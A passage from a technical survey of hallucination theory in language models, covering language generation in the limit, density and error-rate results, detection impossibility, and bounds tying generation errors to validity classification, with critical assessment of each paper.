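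Integers can stand in for strings. Suppose the candidate languages are the set of all integers and, for every integer m, the set of integers from m upwards. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, use this family for a later result, but it also shows why identification fails. The adversary begins with 0, 1, 2, 3. If the learner never guesses "0 upwards", the adversary continues forever and the learner fails on that language. So the learner must guess "0 upwards" at some point. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues until the learner guesses "−1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so K is the set of all integers, but the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely many times.

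Always guessing "all integers" doesn't help, because valid strings can't rule out a guess that is too large. If K is "−5 upwards", every example fits both the wrong guess and the right one. A single labelled error, such as "−6 is not in the language", would rule out the wrong guess.

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which families of languages a learner can identify. Each language L in the family must have a finite set of strings that do not all appear in any smaller candidate inside L. Once the learner has seen those strings, it can guess L without risking a guess that is too large. In the example, the set of all integers has no such finite set, because any finite collection of integers has a smallest member m, and the candidate "m upwards" contains the whole collection. Every finite family meets Angluin's condition, but many simple infinite families fail it, including the regular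 languages, which are those a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

### Generating without knowing the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's game but changed the task. Their learner has to output a string that belongs to K and that the adversary hasn't yet revealed. It succeeds if all its outputs are correct from some point on. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable family, meaning one whose members can be listed as L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on.

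This is easy for the integers. After seeing 7, the learner can output 8 without knowing where the numbers start, because every candidate that contains 7 also contains 8.

In other families, the learner has no safe choice. In an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, each language consists of an evenly spaced sequence, such as 5, 8, 11, 14 and so on, plus a finite set of stray numbers. Everything the learner has seen so far might be a stray, so no unseen number is certain to be valid. But the learner can take the two largest numbers so far and continue at the same spacing, for example by outputting 17 after 11 and 14. This always works once the two largest numbers are bigger than every stray. The learner therefore eventually stops making errors, though it can never determine from the examples that it has stopped.

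For families in general, an obvious method is to generate from L₁ until an example contradicts it, then from L₂, and so on. This method gets stuck as soon as it reaches a language that contains K and is larger. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids the trap as follows:

1. At step t, take the first t languages on the list and discard any that lack one of the examples.
2. Of the rest, keep each language that lies inside every remaining language before it on the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call these languages critical.
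3. Output an unseen string from the last critical language.

Suppose K is L₄₀. Any earlier language that lacks some string of K drops out when that string appears. Once all such languages have dropped out, the remaining earlier languages all contain K, so K is critical, and any critical language further down the list must be a subset of K. Once t has also reached 40, the last critical language is either K or a subset of it, so every string in it is valid.

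The learner sacrifices completeness because it can't tell which critical language is K. It therefore always uses the smallest one it has found, and it may keep finding smaller ones. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner that is supposed to generate positive integers and outputs only powers of ten. Similarly, a learner of English could produce "this generator is good", "this generator is very good" and so on forever without making a mistake.

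This failure is called mode collapse. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of generative model that often learned to produce only a few types of output. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) see a version of mode collapse in the worry that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are making people's writing more uniform.

### Validity with full breadth

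Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better algorithm could avoid both hallucination and mode collapse. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that usually none can. They require the strings a model produces with positive probability to be exactly the unseen strings of K, so any extra string is a hallucination and any missing one is mode collapse. If a family isn't identifiable, no algorithm in a broad class can meet this requirement.

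The proof relies on the fact that a model that covers K exactly can also test whether a string is in K. At step n, a learner could compare each language on the list with the model's possible outputs and the examples so far, checking only the first n of all possible strings, and guess the first language that matches. Every wrong language differs from K on some string, so those listed before K would eventually be ruled out. The learner would then have identified K, which is impossible for these families.

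The proof requires only that a program can decide whether the model could produce a given string. Models that generate text token by token meet this requirement, because a program can multiply the probabilities of the string's tokens and check whether the result is zero. The theorem therefore covers today's language models, even when they call on other software.

The conflict also arises without an adversary. Kalavasis and colleagues mainly study examples drawn at random from a distribution that gives every string in K some probability. For a family that isn't identifiable, the learner's chance of failing to achieve both validity and full breadth doesn't shrink to zero, however many examples it sees. If the learner needs only validity, its chance of failure can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

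The definition of what a model "can produce" is harder to defend. A standard language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so it automatically has full breadth and fails on validity. The theorem is informative only for systems that rule some strings out, for example by sampling only from the most likely tokens at each step. Even then, the definition treats a false string with a probability of one in a trillion the same as one the model produces every day.

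Weaker forms of breadth are nearly as hard to achieve. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that letting the model miss finitely many valid strings doesn't help if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. Charikar and Pabbaraju relaxed the requirement further. In their version, the examples stop at some point and the generator continues alone. It may make finitely many errors, and both the examples and its own earlier outputs count towards covering K.

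No algorithm can achieve even this for the integer family, whether or not a program can decide what the model could produce. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator, in its current state, would produce only finitely many negative numbers. It then reveals −1 and continues until the generator would produce only finitely many numbers below −1, and so on. K is again the set of all integers, and the generator keeps returning to a state where it would miss almost all the negative integers.

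For another family, the lenient definition almost removes the conflict. The candidates are the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. A learner can't identify K, because a number that hasn't appeared may still appear later. Yet a generator that ignores the examples and outputs 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on covers the whole language with at most one error. No generator can meet Kalavasis and colleagues' stricter definition for this family, because that definition doesn't count earlier outputs. So a proof that validity conflicts with breadth may concern a failure as small as one false string.

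Labelled errors remove the conflict. Suppose the adversary goes through every possible string and says whether it is valid. Gold showed that the learner can then identify K from any countable family by listing the family's languages and guessing the first one that fits all the labels so far. A language that is too large is ruled out when a string it contains is labelled invalid. Once the learner has identified K, it can generate all of K and nothing else.

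Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. The support is fairly weak because the proof relies on every string eventually getting a correct label. Human raters see only a tiny fraction of possible outputs, and developers often ask them which answer they prefer rather than whether an answer is true.

### How much of a language a generator can cover

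If full breadth is too much to ask, a generator might still cover a good part of the language. Kleinberg and Wei measure this by putting all strings in a fixed order, for example by importance. Let K[n] be the first n strings of K in that order, and D the valid strings that the generator outputs before the adversary reveals them. The lower density of the output is

lim inf |D ∩ K[n]| / n as n → ∞

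This is roughly the share of K[n] that the generator is sure to cover once n is large. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can score zero. Kleinberg and Wei found one that always scores at least 1/8, and in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) they raised the guarantee to 1/2.

No deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2, because on each turn the adversary can reveal the earliest valid string that neither side has named, and so take half of every initial stretch of the language. The half that the generator misses is therefore in the training examples. Cai and colleagues show that a randomized generator can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary has to fix the order of its examples in advance.

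Cai and colleagues also found a much simpler way to reach 1/2, which helps explain why the original algorithm does so badly. Their learner considers more languages only after its current guess has fit the examples for a long time, and the required wait grows exponentially. While it waits, it outputs the earliest unnamed strings from that guess. By the time an example refutes the guess, the learner has usually covered so many strings that the loss is negligible. The original algorithm's output becomes sparse because it moves to smaller languages faster than validity requires.

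However, density counts all the output of a generator that never stops learning. Developers stop training a model and release it, so users depend on the range of that one model. Kleinberg and Wei consider algorithms that choose a language from the list at each step and, from some point on, choose only languages inside K. The best of these algorithms keep returning to languages that cover essentially all of K. But for some families, every such algorithm must also keep returning to languages that cover almost none of it, so a developer who stopped training at the wrong moment would get a valid but very narrow model.

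### Errors that never stop

In all these versions the learner must eventually stop making errors, or almost stop. Real models show no sign of doing so. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, therefore allow errors to continue forever at a limited rate. If |Wₜ| is the number of wrong outputs in the first t steps, the learner has an error rate of at most β when

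lim sup |Wₜ| / t ≤ β as t → ∞

A learner that is wrong at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but its error rate approaches zero. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that a learner can generate some families with infinitely many errors at a rate of zero, but not with finitely many errors. They also find a strict hierarchy, where for every β above 0 and up to 1, some family allows an error rate of β but nothing lower.

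These families are all uncountable, which means no list can contain all their members. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes only finitely many errors on any countable family. All programs and grammars can be listed, so a family is countable if each of its languages has its own program or grammar. The hierarchy therefore does not apply to such families.

Arbitrary facts are different. Imagine infinitely many people, each of whom could have any of 365 birthdays. By Cantor's diagonal argument, no list contains every possible combination of birthdays. Whenever a deterministic learner names a date for someone who hasn't come up yet, the adversary can give that person a different birthday, so the learner is wrong every time. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that some families of languages are this hard. For any algorithm, such a family contains a language from which the algorithm never generates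 a correct string. Real populations are finite, so the comparison is loose. But the learner in the birthday example fails because there is no pattern to find, whereas Gold's learner fails because it can't rule out a pattern that is too broad.

Allowing a learner more errors doesn't, in general, let it cover more of the language. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a family of languages that a learner can generate with finitely many errors but only at density zero, and no number of extra errors raises the density. For any density α from 0 to 1/2 and any error rate β above 0, they also construct a family for which no learner can exceed density α, whatever its error rate, or bring its error rate below β, whatever its density.

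### Detecting hallucinations

If a model can't avoid errors, another program might catch them. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector that receives valid strings from K and can check whether a given model could produce any particular string. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether everything the model could produce is valid. They prove that such a detector exists for a family exactly when the family is identifiable.

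If a learner can identify K, detection is straightforward. The detector checks more and more strings, looking for one that the model could produce but that isn't in K.

The proof of the converse uses the detector to identify K. The learner runs the detector on each candidate language as if it were a model. The examples eliminate every candidate that lacks part of K, and the detector eliminates every candidate that contains something outside K. The first candidate on the list to pass both tests is K. A detector for a family that isn't identifiable would therefore make identification possible where Gold and Angluin proved it impossible.

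Labelled errors again change the result. If the detector eventually sees every string with a correct label, it can detect hallucinations for every countable family by checking whether the model could produce any string labelled invalid. The theorem doesn't give the number of labels the detector needs.

Karbasi and colleagues suggest that their result explains why language models are poor at spotting hallucinations without outside feedback, but it explains less than that. The theorem is about certifying that a whole model never hallucinates, while someone checking a chatbot's answer wants to know whether one statement is false. Checking one statement can be easy even when certifying the model is impossible. For example, anyone with an encyclopedia can reject a wrong birthday for Einstein without knowing what else the chatbot might say.

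### Whether any observed error tests the theory

The proofs concern what happens in the limit, so they are hard to test. A model that is wrong today might stop making errors after more data, so no finite record of mistakes can refute the claim that generation is possible. The theory also gives no bound on how long this might take. Charikar and Pabbaraju describe an algorithm whose required number of examples depends on K but not on the order in which the examples appear. They also prove that no algorithm can offer this guarantee in general if it can only check whether particular strings belong to particular languages.

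Real systems also have a maximum output length, which leaves finitely many possible strings and therefore finitely many possible languages. Every finite family of languages is identifiable, so strictly speaking, the impossibility theorems don't apply to any deployed assistant. They might still indicate which problems need impractical amounts of data, but the proofs don't include estimates of those amounts.

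Gold's game makes another idealisation that matters more for rare facts: every valid string eventually appears as an example, whereas a stranger's birthday may never appear in any training text. Kleinberg and Wei's 2025 follow-up relaxes this assumption. If the adversary reveals only a part of K with lower density α, a generator can still guarantee a density of α/2, because the candidate languages are on a list and the generator can infer something about the missing strings from the examples.

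This also explains an apparent contradiction with Das and Srivastava, who proved that a model that outputs anything new almost certainly hallucinates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner outputs only new strings, yet it eventually stops making errors. Das and Srivastava assume that the data make no unseen statement more likely to be true than any other, which is a suitable assumption for facts like birthdays or what someone ate for lunch. A list of candidate languages can connect seen strings to unseen ones, as the rules of grammar and arithmetic do.

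The game has no real equivalent of abstention. The learner must output a new string at every step, but it isn't asked questions, so it can keep to safe subjects. An assistant's user chooses the subject, so the assistant's safe option is to decline. If "I don't know" counts as valid, declining reduces breadth but not validity, so the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues is compatible with an assistant that never states a falsehood.

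False birthdays are a poor match for the theory. A person has only one birthday, so a single true statement rules out 364 false ones, and valid examples serve the same purpose as labelled errors. In a finite population, no possible set of birthdays lies inside another, so Angluin's condition holds. Invented references fit the theory much better, because a model can read millions of real titles without meeting one that contradicts the guess that every plausible title belongs to a real paper. But the game still leaves out the log loss used in real training, which slightly penalises any probability that a model gives to titles that never occur.

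In the nearest experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT models on artificial grammars and measured the accuracy and diversity of the output. Kalavasis and colleagues cite the results as a sign that real models can balance the two, though imperfectly. A more direct test would train the same network on two families of artificial languages, only one of which meets Angluin's condition, and compare the error rates at equal breadth. If the rates were the same, the difficulty of identification would not be the cause of the errors.

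## 2025: Hallucination as a failure or limit of ideal inference

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 explain hallucination by comparing models with an ideal reasoner. What they can establish depends on whether the ideal reasoner would also err. It would usually be wrong if it had to guess a stranger's birthday, but it wouldn't mix up two scientists if it knew the relevant facts and the question ruled one of them out.

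### Four requirements for a perfect answer

Michał Karpowicz argues that the ideal is impossible. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, which he first posted in June 2025, he treats answering a question as an auction. The bidders are parts of the model, such as attention heads. Each has some private knowledge and submits a bid, which is its contribution to the answer. A fixed rule combines the bids into a response and sets a payment, positive or negative, for each bidder. A bidder's utility is the value it places on the response minus its payment. A perfect system would meet four requirements:

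1. Truthfulness: each bidder does best by reporting its knowledge accurately, whatever the others report.
2. Conservation of semantic information: the payments add up to zero. Karpowicz intends this to stop the system from creating knowledge out of nothing.
3. Participation: a bidder with relevant knowledge never loses by taking part.
4. Knowledge-constrained optimality: of all the responses it could derive from what it knows, the system picks the one with the highest total value to the bidders, after subtracting a cost for missing or fabricated facts.

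The proof uses a theorem by the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. If honesty is always a bidder's best policy and the outcome is optimal, every payment must follow one formula. It credits the bidder with the value of the response to everyone else, then adds an adjustment hᵢ that depends only on the other bidders' reports. The payments therefore cancel out only if the adjustments add up to the total credit, Ω:

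h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ = Ω

Suppose two bidders know the same fact, which is worth 1 to the answer. Then Ω is 1 if at least one of them reveals it and 0 otherwise. If only bidder 1 reveals the fact, h₂ has to rise by 1, and if only bidder 2 does, h₁ has to rise by the same amount. If both reveal it, the adjustments add up to 2 but Ω is only 1, so the payments can't balance. If the bidders instead know different facts worth 1 each, Ω is 2 when both reveal them, and the payments balance.

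Karpowicz originally stated the theorem for any question that requires combining knowledge from several sources. His revised version covers only "contested" knowledge, which in his simplest model means that all the bidders share some relevant fact. He now stresses that the theorem doesn't apply to every model or question. It also fails if one available response can express the whole relevant truth, or if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average. The proof doesn't use the participation requirement.

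The revised theorem doesn't fit the errors that models make. It applies when every component knows the same true fact, but no component knows, for example, a stranger's birthday, so the payments in that case can balance. A system can also give up the second requirement, leaving its payments unbalanced, without stating anything false. Karpowicz gives the example of a model that knows two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but doesn't know the outcome. If it says only that, it uses all its knowledge and invents nothing. His only objection is that this answer may seem less satisfying than a decisive one.

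### Whether attention heads bid

The auction is also a doubtful description of a transformer. Auctions need specially designed payments because bidders may gain by lying. An attention head computes a fixed function of its input, and training adjusts all the heads to reduce the same loss, so no head has a separate objective. Karpowicz replies that the components are only algorithms, and that the players are the people who design and train the model. But those people want the same thing from every head, so there is no conflict for payments to resolve. He also acknowledges that heads share signals, so their knowledge isn't independent.

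The theorem's payments have no clear counterpart in a real model. Karpowicz suggests attention mass, the weights a head uses to divide its attention among tokens. Each head's weights add up to 1, but the payments in the theorem can be arbitrarily large, so he has to reinterpret or rescale them.

Karpowicz also works through an example in which a tiny transformer continues the phrase "The quick brown". One head favours "fox", another favours "dog", and the model gives "fox" the highest probability, 31.6%. He adds up the log loss that each of four components would have had alone, then subtracts the log loss of the combined prediction. This leaves a surplus of 5.563, which he treats as a failure of conservation.

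However, the surplus is positive for any components. For the same output, a surplus of 5.268 would remain even if all four components agreed perfectly. Merging two components into one changes the surplus but not the model's output. The model's top prediction is also correct. Karpowicz accepts that the surplus measures neither truth nor support by evidence, so its connection with hallucination remains unexplained.

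### When a strong prior outweighs the evidence

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, assume an ideal predictor that reasons correctly, and blame hallucination on the model's departure from it. They measure this departure for a prompt z by the total variation distance between the model's predictions P and the ideal ones P*:

ℓ(z) = ½ Σ_y |P(y | z) − P*(y | z)|

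The sum runs over all possible answers y. The distance is 0 if the predictions match, and 1 if they have no answers in common.

In this account, a model picks out a key feature of the prompt, retrieves a task associated with it and answers accordingly. How often each combination of feature and task appears in the training data determines its prior probability. For example, a person might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because people usually walk short distances, but the person needs to bring the car.

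Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that in the training text, distance settles such questions 20 times as often as the purpose of the trip does. Suppose also that the model treats the words "car wash" as five times as likely when purpose is what matters. By Bayes' rule,

odds of walking = 20 × 1/5 = 4

The model therefore gives "walk" a probability of 80%. If the ideal predictor gives it 5%, the loss is 0.75.

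The model in this example applies Bayes' rule correctly, and any reasoner with the same prior and the same view of the evidence would also recommend walking. Its mistake is giving too little weight to the words "car wash", since nobody can wash a car without bringing it. If the model treated those words as a thousand times as likely when purpose matters than when it doesn't, the odds would be 50 to 1 in favour of driving.

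Hu and colleagues go further in their main theorem and assume that the prompt doesn't shift the odds between the two candidates at all. The more frequent pattern then wins, but this comes close to assuming the conclusion. They defend the assumption for features that rarely appear together in training, and in an appendix they let the prompt shift the odds by a limited factor. A strong enough prior still outweighs that shift, as in the example above. They also prove that when a model prefers the wrong answer, the loss is at least half the sum of the model's preference for the wrong answer and the ideal predictor's preference for the right one. In the example these are 0.6 and 0.9, which again gives 0.75.

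### Known facts and wrong choices

To test the account, the researchers used Gemini to write 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described someone who could be either scientist, then added a fact that ruled one out. Given only the two names and this description, models had error rates ranging from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. With both scientists' profiles added, DeepSeek's error rate fell to 3.4%, and six of the eight configurations made no errors.

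Separate questions, one for each scientist, also tested knowledge of the decisive fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, answered both correctly in 76.3% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19.0% of those. These mistakes made up 60.7% of all its errors, so missing knowledge doesn't explain most of them. A higher reasoning setting reduced its overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, as one would expect if it had the facts but didn't always use them.

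These errors also differ from guesses about a stranger's birthday, which vary from one attempt to the next. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, a detector that looks for disagreement between repeated answers scored 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. However, the answers could not vary much because there were only two names to choose from.

The experiment is better evidence that the models' inference is faulty than that frequency causes the fault. All eight configurations made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas they would have made more if they simply favoured names they had seen often. GPT-5.2, on a high reasoning setting, was wrong in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or an institution. That is plausible, but they couldn't count such links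 in the models' training data, so their claim that frequency is the cause remains untested.

### Knowledge overshadowing

The effect of frequency is easier to test in models that researchers train from scratch. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* to study how common knowledge can suppress rarer knowledge, an idea that *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had already explored. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

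Their training data consisted of artificial statements in two groups that shared most of their tokens. In the common group, the remaining tokens led to answer A, and in the rare group they led to answer B. A hallucination meant giving answer A to a prompt from the rare group. The researchers divided the rate of such errors by the rate at which the model correctly answered A for the common group, and called the result R. They found that

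R = α log(P/P_c)

where P is the number of common statements for each rare one, and α and P_c are constants. Multiplying P by ten therefore always adds the same amount to R. This can hold only over a limited range, because the formula gives negative rates for small P and rises without limit for large P. R followed the same pattern as the prompt became longer relative to its distinguishing tokens, and as the model became larger.

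An ideal learner wouldn't make these errors, because the training data include the right answer for the rare group. A model that ignored the distinguishing tokens would do best to give answer A a probability of P/(P + 1), or 91% when P is 10. The blind guess of Kang and colleagues is similar, but it ignores the whole question rather than part of it.

The researchers used the curves from these experiments to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on invented facts. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true rate, which would be four percentage points for a true rate of 50%. Their finding that larger models are more prone to overshadowing goes against the idea that hallucinations come mainly from limited memory.

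Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why the law holds is less convincing. They derive an upper bound on a model's error on the common statements, and this bound falls as those statements become more numerous and longer. But making fewer errors on common statements doesn't imply making more on rare ones.

Their attempt to correct the errors is better evidence about the cause. They compared a model's predictions with and without the neglected words, then favoured answers whose probability rose when the words were present. This raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on a set of questions about time from 41.4% to 65.0%. The model could evidently have answered many of these questions correctly if it had weighted every word properly.

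The effect of length is harder to establish in commercial models. When a prompt described a dead cat being put in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave it no chance of being alive. When the prompt described the box and its contents at greater length, the model put the chance at 50%. This suggests that length matters, but the example is hand-picked, and the longer prompt also looks more like the famous thought experiment.

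### Who defines the ideal

Hu and colleagues' definition doesn't specify what information the ideal predictor has. If the predictor always gives the right answer, every error is a departure from it and the theory explains nothing. A model could then fall short of the predictor just by lacking a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, without reasoning badly. If the predictor has only the training data and the birthday isn't there, it can only guess, and a model that guesses in the same way has no loss but is nearly always wrong.

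The researchers also wrote 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The answer key defines the ideal here. In one question, someone needs to tell a theatre's projection operator, who is running live supertitles, where to find a spare cable. The researchers marked "send the note over the show chat" as correct and "walk up and tell the operator" as wrong, but people who work in theatres might reasonably disagree.

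Their questions about scientists avoid much of this problem because they compare a model's choice with its own answers about the same facts. If the choice and the answers conflict, the model has made a mistake whatever the truth is. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by creating training data that determine the correct answer to every prompt. Karpowicz relies on outside labels for what is true, and argues that his theorem holds however people assign them.

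### The same evidence in a different order

An ideal reasoner should also reach the same conclusion regardless of the order of the evidence, if that order carries no information. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answer. *Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Chlon, 2025) studies why transformers fail the test. A transformer receives each token's position, so moving a piece of evidence can change its prediction. The paper describes such models as "Bayesian in expectation, not in realization", because averaging their predictions over many orders brings them closer to the ideal.

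They measure how far a model's probability for an answer typically lies from its average over all orders of the evidence. If moving a piece of evidence from position t to t + 1 has an effect proportional to 1/t, this distance grows no faster than the logarithm of n, the number of pieces, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is roughly ln n.

Chlon and colleagues tested this on 3,059 questions with two possible answers and between 3 and 60 pieces of evidence. They report that the distance rose by 0.377 for each unit of ln n in Qwen2-7B and by 0.147 in Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen2 figure implies a total rise of 1.13 between 3 and 60 pieces, but a difference between probabilities can't exceed 1, so the fitted quantity must be on a different scale from the one in the theorem. Averaging predictions over different orders of the evidence reduced the log loss on the model's original answer by 0.104 nats (a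 nat is about 1.44 bits) for Qwen2 and 0.010 for Llama. Some reduction is guaranteed whenever the predictions differ, so only its size is informative.

They also calculate how much information a reliable answer requires. Raising the probability of a correct answer from q to p takes at least

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

nats. To reach 95%, a model that starts at 10% needs 1.99 nats, and one that starts at 2% needs 3.52. Chlon and colleagues propose that a model should abstain if the evidence provides less than this. Their ideal reasoner therefore has no need to hallucinate when evidence is scarce.

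In a randomised test, models received four pieces of evidence, and the number that supported the answer varied. Accuracy was 45.6 percentage points higher with three supporting pieces than with none, and hallucinations were 17.6 points lower. Longer prompts can't explain the improvement, since the number of pieces stayed the same, but almost any theory would predict that relevant evidence helps. In a separate audit of 528 questions, the paper's rule for abstaining brought hallucinations close to zero, with the model declining to answer 24% of the time.

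Chlon and colleagues' measure of information depends on a reference distribution, which stands in for the ideal reasoner's beliefs. Someone who already had the correct distribution wouldn't need the model's answer, so anyone who uses the measure has to estimate the distribution, and may do so badly. *Predictable Compression Failures* was originally subtitled "Why Language Models Actually Hallucinate". The version presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a narrower subtitle about judging evidence, and the ICML summary limits the study to settings where someone can check the answer.

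## 2025: Generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it

Labelled errors make every countable family of languages learnable in Gold's game, but they would hardly help anyone guess a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with pet photos. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs given enough labelled photos, but if the labels are the pets' birthdays, no algorithm will do well on new photos.

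In September 2025, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang proved that generating valid text is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. Their theorem, which they revised for *Nature* in April 2026, relates a model's error rate to how well the same model could make that distinction.

### The classification task

The theorem starts with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E. "I don't know Zdan's birthday" is valid. "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error, and so is a wrong date for someone's birthday. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors.

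In the classification task, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", a classifier receives one statement and labels it valid or erroneous. Half of the time the statement comes from p, so it is valid. Otherwise it is an error chosen uniformly at random from E. The errors have to be plausible for the task to be useful, because most possible strings are gibberish, and if E included them, a random error would nearly always be easy to spot.

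Any language model can serve as a classifier. It computes its own probability p̂(x) for the statement and accepts the statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err be the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv the share of statements it misclassifies. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is a calibration gap, unrelated to the failure probability that the same letter stood for in earlier bounds. If T is the set of statements above the threshold, then

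δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

### Why the bound holds

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, one of which is to accept a false statement. Each false statement appears in the task with probability 1/(2|E|), so accepting it adds that much to the misclassification rate, err_iiv. The classifier accepts a statement only if the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, so each false statement it accepts adds more than 1/|E| to the model's error rate, err. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

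The other mistake is to reject a valid statement. Call the set of rejected statements B. Rejected valid statements make up a share p(B) of the training text, which supplies half of the task, so these mistakes add p(B)/2 to the misclassification rate and p(B) to twice that rate. The model's output falls in B with probability at least p(B) − δ. Very little of this output can be valid, because B contains at most |V| valid statements and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. At least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E| of the model's output must therefore be false. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

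Suppose V consists of the true birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally common in p, and E of the 364,000 false ones. The training sample covers 800 of these people. A model gives each birthday in the sample the correct probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people. Each of those gets 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects them all, including 200 true ones. Its misclassification rate is 10%. The 800 known birthdays make up 80% of both the text and the model's output, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the model's error rate must be at least 2 × 0.10 − 1/364, or 19.7%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

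If the model instead repeats only the 800 birthdays it has seen, it is never wrong. The classifier still misclassifies 10% of the task, but all of the output lies in T, compared with 80% of the text, so δ rises to 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the more extreme case of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. As a classifier, it rejects nearly every valid statement and is wrong about half the time, but its δ is close to 1, which offsets this error in the bound.

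The factor of two can't be much larger. A model that gives all 365,000 statements the same probability puts none of them above the threshold, so its δ is zero and it rejects every statement. Its misclassification rate is therefore 50%. Twice that is 100%, slightly more than the 99.7% of its output that is false.

The theorem only sets a minimum error rate, so it doesn't fully explain why models rarely misspell words. A good model can separate right spellings from wrong ones, which puts the minimum close to zero, but the model could still make many mistakes. The classification task treats all errors as equally likely, so accepting one popular misspelling adds only 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, where |E| is the number of possible errors, even if the model produces that misspelling half the time. The same is true of common misconceptions, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to errors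 in the training text and leave out of the formal treatment.

### The calibration gap

Training on log loss tends to make δ small, because δ is the size of the slope of the loss when we scale the probabilities of all the statements in T by the same factor. If δ is not zero, scaling them slightly up or down lowers the loss.

If T makes up 80% of the training text but only 60% of the model's output, the best adjustment multiplies the probabilities in T by 8/3 before rescaling the total to 1. This raises T's share of the output to 80% and lowers the loss by about 0.13 bits per text. That reduction is tiny for a long document, so a model can be near the minimum loss and still have a δ of 0.2. The argument also assumes that the network can learn such an adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a more general equivalence between calibration and the absence of loss-reducing adjustments, but they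 also have to assume that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

A small δ is a much weaker property than full calibration, because it involves only one threshold. For example, a weather forecaster's forecasts above 50% might be either 90% or 60%, equally often, with rain on 70% of the days with the higher forecast and 80% of the days with the lower one. The average forecast and the average frequency of rain are both 75%, so the forecaster passes a test at the 50% threshold despite being wrong about both kinds of day. The weakness of this property makes the theorem stronger, because a model that avoids errors on facts it can't classify must fail even this easy test.

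Other researchers use "calibration" for agreement between a model's confidence in an answer and the chance that the answer is correct. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination as miscalibration in this sense, as when a model confidently counts two Rs in "strawberry". The theorem, in which calibration leads to hallucination, uses a different notion. A model that is equally likely to guess any date for a stranger's birthday has a δ of zero, and it is miscalibrated in the other sense only if it presents its guesses as certain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only wrong answers and still have no calibration error in that other sense, provided it stated 0% confidence in each.

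### Questions, answers and abstentions

Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to questions by giving each question c its own sets of valid answers, V_c, and errors, E_c. The theorem keeps its form, but the ratio is now the size of the largest V_c divided by the size of the smallest E_c, and the threshold is 1/min|E_c|.

They then apply it to arbitrary facts, with "I don't know" as a second valid answer to every question. The training text answers question c with some probability α_c and abstains the rest of the time. The singleton rate, sr, is now the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of examples, N. Whatever the training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

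err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in a supplement, relies on the fact that training can't depend on answers the data never reveal. We can therefore imagine that chance picks those answers only after training has finished. Suppose the classifier accepts a share q of the possible answers to such a question. On average it rejects the true answer with probability 1 − q and accepts a random wrong one with probability q. Half of the task uses true answers and half uses wrong ones, so its average misclassification rate on the question is

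(1 − q)/2 + q/2 = 1/2

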